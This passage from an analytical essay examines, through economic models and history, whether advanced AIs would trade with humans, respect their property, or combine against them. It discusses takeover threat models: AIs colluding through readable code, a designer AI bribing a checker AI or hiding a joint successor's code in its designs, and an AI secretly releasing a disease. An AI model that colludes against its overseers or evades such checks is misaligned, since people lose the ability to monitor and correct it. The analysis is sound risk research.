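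Leaving laws out of a model doesn't make them unnecessary, though. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, most principal-agent models assume that contracts can be enforced, and they rarely consider a weak principal with a much abler agent. They also measure how much an agent can extract from its employer, but not what it does with the money. The same post suggests that people would quickly stop using AIs if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That is a good reason to expect enforcement to work at first, but an AI could keep its contracts for years and break them once nobody could enforce them.

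Risk-neutral AIs are also harder to satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over would cooperate only in return for more than half of all resources. For a risk-averse AI with the same chance, whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its resources, just over a quarter would be enough. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, even though Cowen's contract works best with AIs that aren't.

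### Why AIs might defend property

Barnett's case for negotiation relies on the cost of war, but in the same 2024 comments he also argued that AIs would have a reason to protect property. AIs that sold their labour honestly could become far richer than people, so they would gain little more by robbing them. AIs could easily defeat people, but for the same reason would have little to fear from them. AIs would also own things and want to keep other AIs from stealing them. Like Hanson, Barnett compares humans to pensioners, whose savings are safe partly because taking them would make everyone else worry about being next. AIs also become obsolete, so they might want a system that protects those whose work is no longer worth much.

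One critic doubted that AIs would get rich this way, because anyone could train another AI to do the same work. As in the letter-writing example, competition would push an AI's pay down towards its running costs, and the profits would go to whoever owned the hardware. Without wealth of its own, an AI would have little reason to care whether property was secure.

An AI that owns property might leave human property alone for fear that its own would be taken next. Suppose it has property worth 1,000 and would get 50 as its share of what the AIs took from humans. It does better to leave humans alone if the seizure would raise its chance of losing everything by more than 5 percentage points. If other AIs concluded from the seizure that nobody's property was safe, that chance might rise by 20 points, for an expected loss of 200. If they all regarded humans as a special case, it might rise by only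 1 point, for an expected loss of 10, and the AI would join in.

The pensioner comparison is weak here, because no AI expects to become human. A rule against robbing AIs could be as clear as a rule against robbing anyone, and slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free people for centuries. But Barnett's argument gets stronger as AIs get richer. If an AI's share of human property were worth 1 instead of 50, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point would deter it.

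### Trading with an AI instead of fighting it

Under present law an AI has no property to protect. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this makes conflict likely. A company that owns a misaligned AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the law and the police will back the company. The AI can expect this, so it has a reason to disable not only the company but everyone who might help it. The article gives each side these payoffs:

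| | The other side attacks | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| You hold back | 0 | 3,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would get 3,000 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible and say they chose this game partly because it is the hardest to escape.

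Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans who now get 5,000 by attacking an AI that doesn't resist might instead exploit it, keeping 3,500 and leaving it 1,500. The AI would prefer that to the 1,000 it gets from fighting, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they get from leaving the AI alone. A split that both prefer is possible only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. Humans would also be tempted to take the right away later, because they give something up every day they respect it.

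Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. The contracts would cover ordinary deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In their model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would bring. They don't expect a contract to prevent an attack directly, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side.

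### How patient the traders must be

That total counts a deal in the distant future as highly as one today. A note in the article says that discounting would generally mean only that more rounds were needed. But with a discount factor γ, trading forever is worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ),

which reaches 5,000 only if γ is at least 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of deals is worth 300, so no number of rounds would be enough.

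How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, a daily discount factor of 0.9994 is about 0.80 a year, so even a rather impatient AI would keep trading. If they trade once a year, the AI must value next year almost exactly as much as this one. In either case, a year's gains from trade, as a fraction of what an attack would win, must exceed the AI's annual discount rate. That fraction is about 22% with daily deals and only 0.06% with yearly deals.

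Ordinary cheating is much easier to deter. In the article's example of a sale without a contract, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 instead of 3. If the seller then refuses to deal with the buyer again, the buyer gets 1 in every later round. Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), which requires a discount factor of only 0.5. This deterrent works because the cheated seller survives and can withhold future trade. A successful attack ends the game and removes the only party that could have punished the attacker. The attacker loses only the trade it would have had, and the prize can be thousands of times larger than one deal.

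The model also understates the payoff from attacking. It fixes the attacker's total at 5,000 however much the attacker has already earned, so an AI that had made 4,998 from trade would gain only 2 more by attacking. A real attacker would keep its earnings and take the prize as well. The article's appendix has an example with three rounds, in which each deal brings 4 and a successful attack fixes the total at 10. Three deals bring 12, so trading throughout is better. But if the attacker kept the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would give it 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round. Since each could foresee this, neither would have a reason to hold back in the second round, or in the first.

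Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere in the article that trade must have no fixed end to prevent this unravelling. But human work may end at a point both sides can foresee, when machines can do all of it more cheaply. They accept that their argument fails once people have nothing to sell, or once an AI is so strong that it risks nothing by attacking. Citing Noah Smith, they argue that scarce computing power could delay the end of human work for a long time.

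Even when trade is worth more than attack, both sides attacking remains an equilibrium, because a side that holds back while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side must think the other is at least 50% likely to hold back. That threshold falls to about 17% if trade is worth 10,000 and rises to 99.9% if it is worth 5,001. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AIs rights before they are strong enough to attack, so that they have less reason to doubt human intentions. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely or keep their activities fully private. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans lost a war, which would make victory worth less to the AIs.

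These rights do less to deter crimes that nobody traces. A critic of AI rights imagines an AI in a joint project with people who manage their part badly. If the AI could double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a disease that killed them, it might do so despite a 40% chance of being caught. Owning property gives the AI more to lose in court, but it also lets the AI profit from the crime.

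### Humans who own things but do no work

Guive Assadi's 2026 version of the argument doesn't depend on AIs wanting human labour. Assadi works for Mechanize, the automation company that Barnett co-founded. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he describes a future in which AIs do all the work and people live on income from land and companies. AIs with stable goals would also earn wages and own property, and they would leave human property alone because taking it would make their own less secure.

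Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to change the Constitution. He answers that everyone else would then fear for their own property and have less reason to work. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

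Civil war caused part of that collapse, so the figures overstate the effect of confiscation alone. The example also shows that a seizure can be a terrible mistake for those who carry it out and still be permanent for its victims. The Bolsheviks expected to succeed and went ahead, and when the policy failed, the former owners of the great estates and factories didn't get them back.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that property rights are useful mainly because they encourage useful people to work. If humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property and go on protecting everyone who did produce something. Assadi replied that AIs would probably vary in ability. The weakest might still be useful for now, but they would expect newer systems to make them obsolete, leaving them in the same position as humans. They would therefore oppose a rule that took property from those who were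 no longer useful.

This is a better answer than the comparison with pensioners, because it gives AIs a reason to fear the same rule that would hurt humans. But it requires old AIs to stay obsolete and AI progress to continue, since the most advanced AIs would have no successors to fear if progress stopped. Filan suggested that engineers may be able to upgrade an AI in ways that don't work on a human brain. Assadi wondered why humans couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies. If only AIs could keep up, they would have little reason to protect humans.

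### An equilibrium without property

Economists usually start their models of exchange by saying who owns what. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) instead starts with a ranking of people by strength. As in Gans's jungle economy, the strong can take from the weak. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody wants to take what a weaker person holds.

For example, Ada is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cleo. There are three houses, and each person can use only one. Ada and Ben both like the hill house best, and Ben's second choice is the river house. Cleo likes the river house best and the forest house least. Ada takes the hill house, Ben takes the river house, and Cleo gets the forest house. Nobody can get a better house by force, and nobody can get one by agreement because neither Ada nor Ben would swap with Cleo.

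Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an equilibrium always exists in the jungle. They also show that, under standard assumptions, letting people choose in order of strength is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The strongest person has their favourite goods, so any change that hurts nobody must leave those goods where they are. The same is then true of the second strongest person, and so on down the ranking.

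Market prices can even support the outcome. If the hill house costs 3, the river house 2 and the forest house 1, and each person owns the house they live in, everyone stays put. Cleo appears too poor to afford a better house. A visitor would see a peaceful, efficient economy and might not guess that force had settled who owned what.

So arguing that a world with powerful AIs would settle into an equilibrium isn't enough, because AIs could already have taken whatever they wanted by the time it settled. An economy can also be peaceful even when seizure would be worthwhile. Rubinstein points out in his closing remarks that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker side may hand over its goods without a fight.

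The jungle model isn't a forecast, because it assumes that the strong lose nothing by taking things and that the weak can't join forces. It also assumes a limit to what anyone can consume. Cleo keeps a house only because Ada and Ben have no use for a second one. An AI that always had a use for more would leave people nothing, as in Gans's version, unless it lost something by taking things.

*From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz, 2019) models how property and a stable market can arise from bargaining between the strong and the weak, without any government or social contract. But power shapes what people own when they enter that market. AIs might build such a property system for themselves, and the model doesn't require them to start from what humans own now.

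### Losing wealth while the law holds

In *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, Vladimir Slepnev doubts that AIs would keep respecting human property, even if they did at first, AI progressed slowly and no single system took the lead. He argues that keeping people alive would become a less and less profitable use of resources, and that people stop respecting property rights when the gains from ignoring them become large enough, as when farmers displaced nomads. AIs would have less to gain from robbing one another than from robbing humans, because a backward AI could adopt an advanced one's better methods and humans couldn't. AIs could therefore take human resources without fearing that they would be next. This is the most direct reply to Barnett and Assadi, though it assumes that AIs will share their improvements with rivals instead of using them to compete.

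Humans could also end up with a tiny share of wealth without any theft. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes a "dual" economy in which AIs control their own earnings and respect human ownership of machines and buildings. Both sides invest, but the AI economy grows much faster, so the human share of wealth shrinks towards zero. For illustration, suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, and human wealth grows by 3% a year while AI wealth grows by 20%. The two are equal after about 30 years. After 60 years humans own about 1%, although they are nearly six times as rich as when they started.

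People fall behind in this example only because their savings grow more slowly. If they could buy shares in the AI economy, their savings would grow as fast as everyone else's, and they would fall behind only if they spent more of their income than others did. But most people own few shares, and AIs might not sell any. Whether humans keep a large share of wealth depends on what they own when AIs start to earn for themselves, and on how much of the return they reinvest.

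Even with six times the wealth, people could afford less land and energy than before if AIs bid up the prices tenfold. Growiec and colleagues think two economies on one planet may conflict over such resources, and that capable AIs might then disregard human property altogether. They present this as a possibility and don't derive it from their equations.

Someone who owned enough land to live on could refuse every offer for it. But if a farm rose in value from $1 million to $100 million, a 1% yearly tax on it would be $1 million, and a family that couldn't pay would have to sell. The safety of property therefore depends on who makes the laws. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies have no vote, because the country would lose the benefits of doing business with them. If AIs no longer needed anything from humans, they would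 have no such reason to keep taxes on humans low.

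## Whether rival AIs would protect humans or combine against them

Economists who doubt takeover expect competition to make AIs keep each other in check, which might protect even people with nothing left to sell. An AI that seized the world's wealth would endanger every other AI, so its rivals would resist it for their own sake, which would also protect humans. In Thompson's model, people gain from rivalry even without such resistance, because they can flee to an AI that takes less.

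The usual reply is that rival AIs could attack humans together and share the gains. Suppose humans own 60% of the world's resources and four AIs own 10% each. An AI that took everything humans own would hold 70%, and the other three would have good reason to stop it. But if all four seized human property and divided it equally, each would go from 10% to 25%, and the balance of power among them would stay the same.

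A reply to Hanson in *Why not wait on AI risk* calls combining against humans the natural plan for AIs to settle on, a focal point in Schelling's sense, even if they all want different things. European empires, for example, divided up other people's land while fighting each other. The reply also describes a case where humans join all the AIs but one to attack the one left out. That might work, but the winners would then have to ask "who gets voted off the island next?" Hanson and Barnett give the fear of being next as a reason for AIs to leave humans alone, but in this case the same fear discourages AIs from siding with humans.

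### Whether AIs are a natural bloc

Barnett accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than humans can, but he doubts that they will form a single coalition against all humans. He expects this ability to improve gradually and to vary among AIs, so people would see power concentrating and could pull back before the harm was extreme. He also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so humans would never face a perfectly united set of AIs while humans were still in charge.

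The point about gradual change is a good one if people can see the AIs coordinating. The point about timing is less comforting, because if AIs learn to unite only after people have handed over control, people will lack the means to resist them.

Another sceptic points out that an AI that wants paperclips has no more in common with an AI that wants staples than with humans. Misalignment alone therefore doesn't make AIs allies, and anyone who predicts that they will combine against humans has to name some other difference between the two groups. One possible difference is wealth, since humans own nearly everything today and are the most rewarding target. Another is that AIs may find it easier to make deals with each other than with people.

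Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if their AIs were willing to coordinate against humans. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running a copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then provide 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. That number is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the AIs could earn money to rent more computers.

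Karnofsky makes a good argument that AIs wouldn't have to be far more intelligent than people to defeat them. He doesn't show that AIs would combine against people, because he asks readers to suppose that they do "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later essays.

### Copies, informers and joint successors

The 300 million AIs in Karnofsky's example are all copies of one model, which makes it easier to see why they might combine. If they all want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, they have no reason to fight each other. But identical copies can have opposed interests if each wants to serve its own customer or earn rewards for itself. Ten companies that sell products built on one model may compete fiercely for customers while their AIs share a single goal. The protection economists expect from competition therefore depends on how many different sets of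 goals the AIs have, and there may be far fewer of these than there are companies.

Copies would also be less likely to betray each other. If one misaligned AI told people what the others were planning, people could reward it and shut down the rest. Suppose a plot needs twenty different AIs, and each has an independent 5% chance of informing on the others. The chance that none of them informs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95%.

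People might try to improve these odds by paying AIs to inform on a plot. Suppose five AIs have a 50% chance of taking over the world and would divide it equally. Each AI's expected share is a tenth of the world's resources, so an AI that valued every unit of resources equally would want more than a tenth to betray the others. The risk-averse AIs that Forethought recommends would accept less.

People have one advantage in making such offers: they have courts and a record of enforcing contracts. An AI that proposes a revolution is asking the others to trust a lawbreaker, and revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. The plotters could get around this by arranging for each to keep some power afterwards, for example by dividing control of the weapons. People may also fail to make a generous offer in time. And if the AIs were much more intelligent than people, it might be hard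 to tell whether an informer was exposing a plot or framing an honest rival.

AIs that didn't trust each other's promises might build a joint successor, like the one Clifton describes, that pursued a compromise between their goals, and hand over their resources to it. After that they wouldn't need to trust each other, because none of them would have the resources to fight.

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* questions whether AIs could combine their goals. This is simple if each AI has a formula that scores every outcome, but AIs increasingly seem unlikely to contain one. The post also compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Both would need to understand far better what they were looking at.

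One answer is that two AIs could build a successor together without understanding each other's inner workings, much as two companies can set up a joint venture. But each would have to know the other's goals to agree on a fair compromise, and each would have a reason to misrepresent its own. Another answer is that AIs with goals simple enough to merge would outcompete the rest. That may be true, but it gives little idea of when they would do so.

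### Programs that read each other

The best-developed theory of how readable code could help is program equilibrium, from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). It applies to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein use to model humans and AIs, in which both sides would normally attack. Each side gets 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets 0.

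Tennenholtz changes the game by letting each player submit a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack."

1. The two programs are identical, so both hold back and each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits anything else, the comparison fails and the other player's program attacks.
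3. A player whose opponent attacks can get at most 1, so neither player gains by switching to a different program.

The two sides therefore cooperate even if they meet only once, with no court to enforce a deal, no reputation to protect and no concern for each other. Each makes its cooperation conditional on seeing that the other has done the same.

People make conditional commitments too. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and price-matching promises as examples. If two shops each promise to match any lower price, neither can win customers by cutting its own, so both can charge what a monopolist would. The shops have solved their prisoner's dilemma at their customers' expense. An agreement among AIs could similarly benefit the AIs and harm humans.

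Tennenholtz also proves a more general theorem for any number of players. Each player has a floor, the most it can secure for itself when all the others combine to punish it. Any achievable outcome that gives every player at least its floor can be an equilibrium. The proof uses a longer program that specifies each player's part in the agreed outcome and a punishment for anyone whose program differs.

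For example, suppose two AIs and humanity divide 100 units of resources. Each AI could secure 30 even if the other two players turned on it, while humanity could secure only 5. In one possible equilibrium, each AI gets 40 and humanity gets 20. In another, each AI gets 47.5 and humanity gets 5. The theorem doesn't predict which will happen, so it doesn't prove that AIs would exclude humans. It does show that readable code would let AIs keep to an agreement that left humans with only what they could secure on their own, which would be nothing if the AIs could take everything.

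Humans could in principle join such an agreement, but Yudkowsky argues that they couldn't in practice, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he writes that the obvious equilibrium among twenty superintelligences and humanity is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

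He uses the same reasoning against plans to play AIs off against each other. Suppose people ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved a dangerous design. If the checker could verify the commitment, it would gain by approving. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a joint successor inside the design, where the checker would recognise it and people wouldn't.

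How well this works depends on the theorem's assumptions. In Tennenholtz's game, every program is completely readable, always finishes running, and is certain to be the one that makes the choice. A real AI could show its rivals a peaceful program and run another. The simplest version also requires the two programs to match exactly, so a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space would provoke an attack. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run each other instead of comparing their text.

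One program of this kind holds back 10% of the time without looking at the other program. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one level of the simulation happens to hold back, after about ten levels on average. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs hold back. A program that always attacked would get 5 in a tenth of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.4, which is worse than the 3 it would get by holding back. This method depends on what a program does, not how it is written, so it tolerates differences in code that would break the simpler version.

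Today's AIs are neural networks, made of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of intentions. Copies of one model could still check that their numbers match, but they would also have to compare their instructions and memories, which affect what each copy does. AIs from rival companies would need access to each other's networks, which the companies keep secret. People who use one AI to check another could therefore take precautions such as choosing models with different origins and keeping each from seeing the other's code. Yudkowsky expects such precautions to fail once AIs can make good guesses about each other's code. He may be right about superintelligences, but the theorem doesn't establish how good the guesses would have to be or when AIs will be able to make them.

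### Cooperation through similar reasoning

AIs might not need to see each other's code to combine against humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all superintelligences would discover the same ones. Each could then predict what the others would do from its own conclusions, and they could all join a plot without exchanging a message.

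In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose an AI thinks the other AI will make the same choice it does with probability *q*. If it holds back, it expects a payoff of 3*q*. If it attacks, it expects *q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is 5 − 4*q*. Holding back looks better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Most economists would reject this calculation because the AI's choice doesn't cause the other's, and attacking gives it a better outcome whatever the other does. Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose, so it isn't safe to assume that all superintelligences would. Two AIs that reasoned identically about physics might also weigh a gamble differently because they had different goals. The argument is strongest for copies of one model, where *q* could be close to 1.

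### Who would be next

If AIs can't make binding promises to each other, each must ask what its allies would do to it after they won. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model this problem for politics in which no institution can enforce a promise. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, and the members of the coalition that ends up ruling share everything in proportion to their power. In the simplest version, the model has three rules:

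- A coalition can take over a group if it has more than half of the group's total power.
- A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition inside it could take it over and be self-enforcing in turn. A single member always counts as self-enforcing.
- Of all the self-enforcing coalitions strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get the largest shares.

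Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The AIs with 4 and 5 could easily get rid of the weakest. But a pair with unequal powers is never self-enforcing, because the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and would take everything. The AI with 4 can foresee this, so it refuses to attack. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, and no AI can take over alone, because none has more than half of the total power of 12. The three therefore form a self-enforcing coalition.

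Adding humanity, with a power of 2, brings the total to 14, so a coalition needs more than 7 to take over. No single member has that much, and no pair is self-enforcing. That leaves the coalitions of three, all of which are strong enough. Since its members all have different powers, a coalition of three is self-enforcing as long as no member has more than half of the coalition's power. The table also shows the case where humanity's power is only 0.5, which makes the total 12.5, so a coalition needs more than 6.25.

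| Coalition | Total power (and half) if humanity has 2 | Self-enforcing? | Total power (and half) if humanity has 0.5 | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 3 and 4 | 9 (4.5) | Yes | 7.5 (3.75) | No |
| Humanity, 3 and 5 | 10 (5) | Yes | 8.5 (4.25) | No |
| Humanity, 4 and 5 | 11 (5.5) | Yes | 9.5 (4.75) | No |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 (6) | Yes | 12 (6) | Yes |

When humanity has 2 units of power, the coalition with the least power is humanity and the two weaker AIs. Humanity gets 2/9 of everything, or 22%. The weakest AI gets 33% instead of the 25% it would get in a coalition of the three AIs, and the middle AI gets 44% instead of 33%. Both prefer humanity to the strongest AI because humanity takes a smaller share.

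When humanity has a strength of 0.5, the weakest AI can't accept this deal. Once the strongest AI was gone, the AI with a strength of 4 would be stronger than the weakest AI and humanity combined, who have 3.5, and would take everything. Every other coalition that includes humanity fails for the same reason, so the three AIs rule together and humanity gets nothing.

In this example, humanity must be strong enough to help the weaker of its two allies hold off the stronger. Each AI is weaker than the next by 1, so humanity needs a power of at least 1. If the AIs' powers tripled from 3, 4 and 5 to 9, 12 and 15 while humanity's stayed at 2, the gap would grow to 3 and the AIs would exclude humanity. Rivalry among AIs therefore protects humans only while humans are strong enough to make up the gap between their allies, and they could lose that protection if the AIs grew more powerful and they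 did not.

Being too strong is also dangerous for humanity. If humanity has a power of 6, its coalition with the two weaker AIs has a power of 13, while the three AIs together have only 12. Each of the weaker AIs gets a larger share by joining the other AIs, so all three combine against humanity even though it is stronger than any one of them.

Evenly matched AIs don't make humans safe either. If all three AIs had a power of 4, two of them would form a self-enforcing pair, since neither would have more than half of the pair's power. They would exclude humanity and the third AI, unless humanity had at least as much power as each AI. Small differences in strength can therefore change who rules, which makes the model a poor tool for forecasting.

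Acemoglu and colleagues assume that nobody can make a binding promise, and humanity's place in the first example depends on this. Program equilibrium is a theory of how AIs might overcome their distrust by binding themselves through readable code. The AIs with 3 and 5 have a combined power of 8, which is enough to take over when humanity has 2. With a binding promise to share, the weaker would get 3/8, or 37.5%, instead of the 33% it gets alongside humanity, so the two would exclude everyone else. Humanity's best protection in this model is therefore the distrust between AIs.

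### When wealth is power

Powers are fixed in that model, but an AI that seized factories and computers would become stronger. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) models a world without government in which any coalition can rob a weaker one, without loss and with certain success. In its main example, power is wealth, so a robbery succeeds if those who would gain from it together own more than those who would lose. Everyone else stays out of it.

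*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) explains that a division of wealth in this world is completely safe from robbery only if it gives everything to one player or half each to two. Otherwise, all the others together could rob anyone with less than half, and anyone with more than half could rob everyone else.

More divisions of wealth survive if players think ahead. Suppose one AI has half of the wealth, a second AI has a quarter and humanity has a quarter. The richest AI could rob humanity if the second AI stayed out. But it would then own three-quarters of the wealth and could rob the second AI too. The second AI therefore sides with humanity, and together they have half of the wealth, just enough to resist.

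Jordan proves that a division in this game is stable exactly when every player has either nothing or a share from the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose three AIs have 50%, 25% and 15%, and humanity has 10%. If the AI with 15% takes humanity's 10%, the AIs have 50%, 25% and 25%. This division is stable, so the two richer AIs have no reason to intervene. Their fear of being robbed next protects humans only if robbing humans would leave an unstable division.

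In any stable division where nobody owns everything, at least two players hold the smallest nonzero share. The total and every larger share are even multiples of that share, so the number of players holding it must be even. If humans held the smallest share, the division could be stable only if some AIs were equally poor. Assadi's obsolete AIs could meet this condition, as long as they didn't catch up with the newest ones.

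The exact fractions should not be taken literally, because they depend on the model's assumptions that robbery uses up nothing and that the slightest advantage guarantees success. If attackers lost something in a fight, small imbalances wouldn't matter, and many more divisions would be stable. The model also has no production, so the robber gains everything the robbed player loses.

Jung adds geography to the game by letting players combine their power only when they are in the same region. This can leave victims unable to help each other in time. But if players can foresee what will happen, the stable divisions of wealth are the same as before.

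A large enough difference in natural strength changes the outcome much more. In *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015), one player is so strong that it can rob three weaker players, even when they combine, at every division of wealth except four. At those four, the weaker players own everything and can barely hold it off. MacKenzie and colleagues designed the example to settle a mathematical question, so the four exceptions are artificial. Without them, the strong player could always take everything, even if the weaker players formed an alliance.

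### A balance that leaves humans out

Humans wouldn't necessarily be safe if AIs failed to combine. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* treats failed bargaining between AIs as an existential risk in its own right. AIs fighting over power stations and data centres would be fighting where people live. Barnett is also very concerned about such a conflict, which he compares to a third world war with robot armies. He sees it as a breakdown of the institutions that keep the peace, which calls for different remedies than misalignment does.

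A peaceful balance between AIs could also be bad for humans. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) think that one AI may eventually dominate the others, but that a long-lasting balance between competing AIs would also reduce human power and access to resources. They make this point in a single sentence, without a model, but their account of how people might give up control voluntarily suggests a reason. Companies that let AIs make decisions can save money and gain customers, and their competitors then have to do the same. People who would rather keep control may give it up because keeping it would make them slower than their competitors.

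Suppose a company that leaves every decision to AIs grows by 20% a year, while one that waits for human approval grows by 10%. If they start at the same size, the first is almost 14 times as large after 30 years. No AI has to rob or deceive anyone for this to happen, and stronger competition makes it happen faster. Governments could remove the advantage by requiring human approval everywhere. Growiec and Prettner doubt that people could hold back the technology for long, because anyone determined enough to use it would gain so much.

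## Historical cases of trade and seizure between unequal parties

### Native nations between two empires

European empires divided up other people's land, but they also needed some of those people as allies against each other. Eastern North America before 1763 is therefore a test of the claim that rival powers protect a weaker party. Britain and France both claimed land there, and a Native nation that disliked one empire's terms could turn to the other. Suppose a nation would accept 40 for some land or for its help in a war, and that Britain would pay up to 90 and France up to 100. The nation can get at least 90 if both empires bid, but may have to settle for little more than 40 if only one does.

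In 1763 France gave up its claims in Canada and in the lands just west of the Allegheny Mountains. Carlos, Feir and Redish, in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022), write that France's departure changed the balance of power between the Native nations and the British Crown. Britain recognised the land as Indigenous territory in a royal proclamation that year instead of seizing it at once, and some colonists who had hoped to settle there regarded this as theft. But the proclamation also made the Crown the only legal buyer of the land.

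Rivalry returned after the American Revolution. The United States had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from British Canada in which Native nations might side with Britain. According to Carlos and colleagues, the Native nations had the stronger bargaining position, and by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the country "finds an Indian war too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruding settlers. Candela and Geloso (2020) point out in *Trade or raid* that Britain also had a reason to avoid conflict on its side of the border, because it needed Native fighters to supplement its own troops.

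The governments later ended much of this competition through deals with each other. The United States bought France's claim to Louisiana in 1803 and acquired Florida in 1819. Carlos and colleagues argue that in these deals, which maps usually show as land purchases, the United States acquired only the exclusive right to negotiate with the nations that owned the land. Each deal left those nations with one fewer possible buyer or ally. Rival AIs could similarly agree on which of them would deal with which humans. The American case supports the economists' view of rivalry only while the rivals needed Native help and had not settled their claims with each other.

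### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) is the best-known economic account of what followed. Its model, like Fearon's, starts from the losses both sides avoid by making a treaty, but also includes the difficulty of negotiating one. Anderson and McChesney ask what could reduce the losses from fighting or make negotiating harder.

In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them, according to a newspaper summary of research quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. The number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War, and in 1871 Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations.

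Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Before that, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Suppose some land is worth 100 to them, buying it by treaty costs 70, and a war for it costs 90. If the settlers pay for everything, a treaty leaves them with 30 and a war with 10, so they prefer the treaty. If taxpayers elsewhere pay 60 of the war's cost, a war leaves the settlers with 70, so they press for war even though it costs the country 20 more than a treaty.

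Taxpayers helped pay for treaties too, since only the federal government could legally buy the land. If taxpayers covered two-thirds of the cost either way, settlers would pay about 23 for the treaty and 30 for the war, and would still prefer the treaty. An army therefore makes war the better option for settlers only if taxpayers cover a larger share of the cost of war than of treaties. A permanent army can have this effect because the government pays its soldiers whether they fight or not, so one more campaign adds little to its costs. The United States kept 25,000 soldiers after the Civil War. Officers also had careers and budgets to protect, and The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* quotes General Sherman wondering in 1866 how to find "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

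The same article draws a second explanation from the model. Eastern nations were mostly farmers with clear boundaries, while the Plains nations followed the bison, which made it harder to establish who could sell what. This may have made some treaties harder to negotiate, but Carlos and colleagues warn against treating western land as unowned. Native nations understood territorial boundaries, and every part of the continent was claimed by at least one nation.

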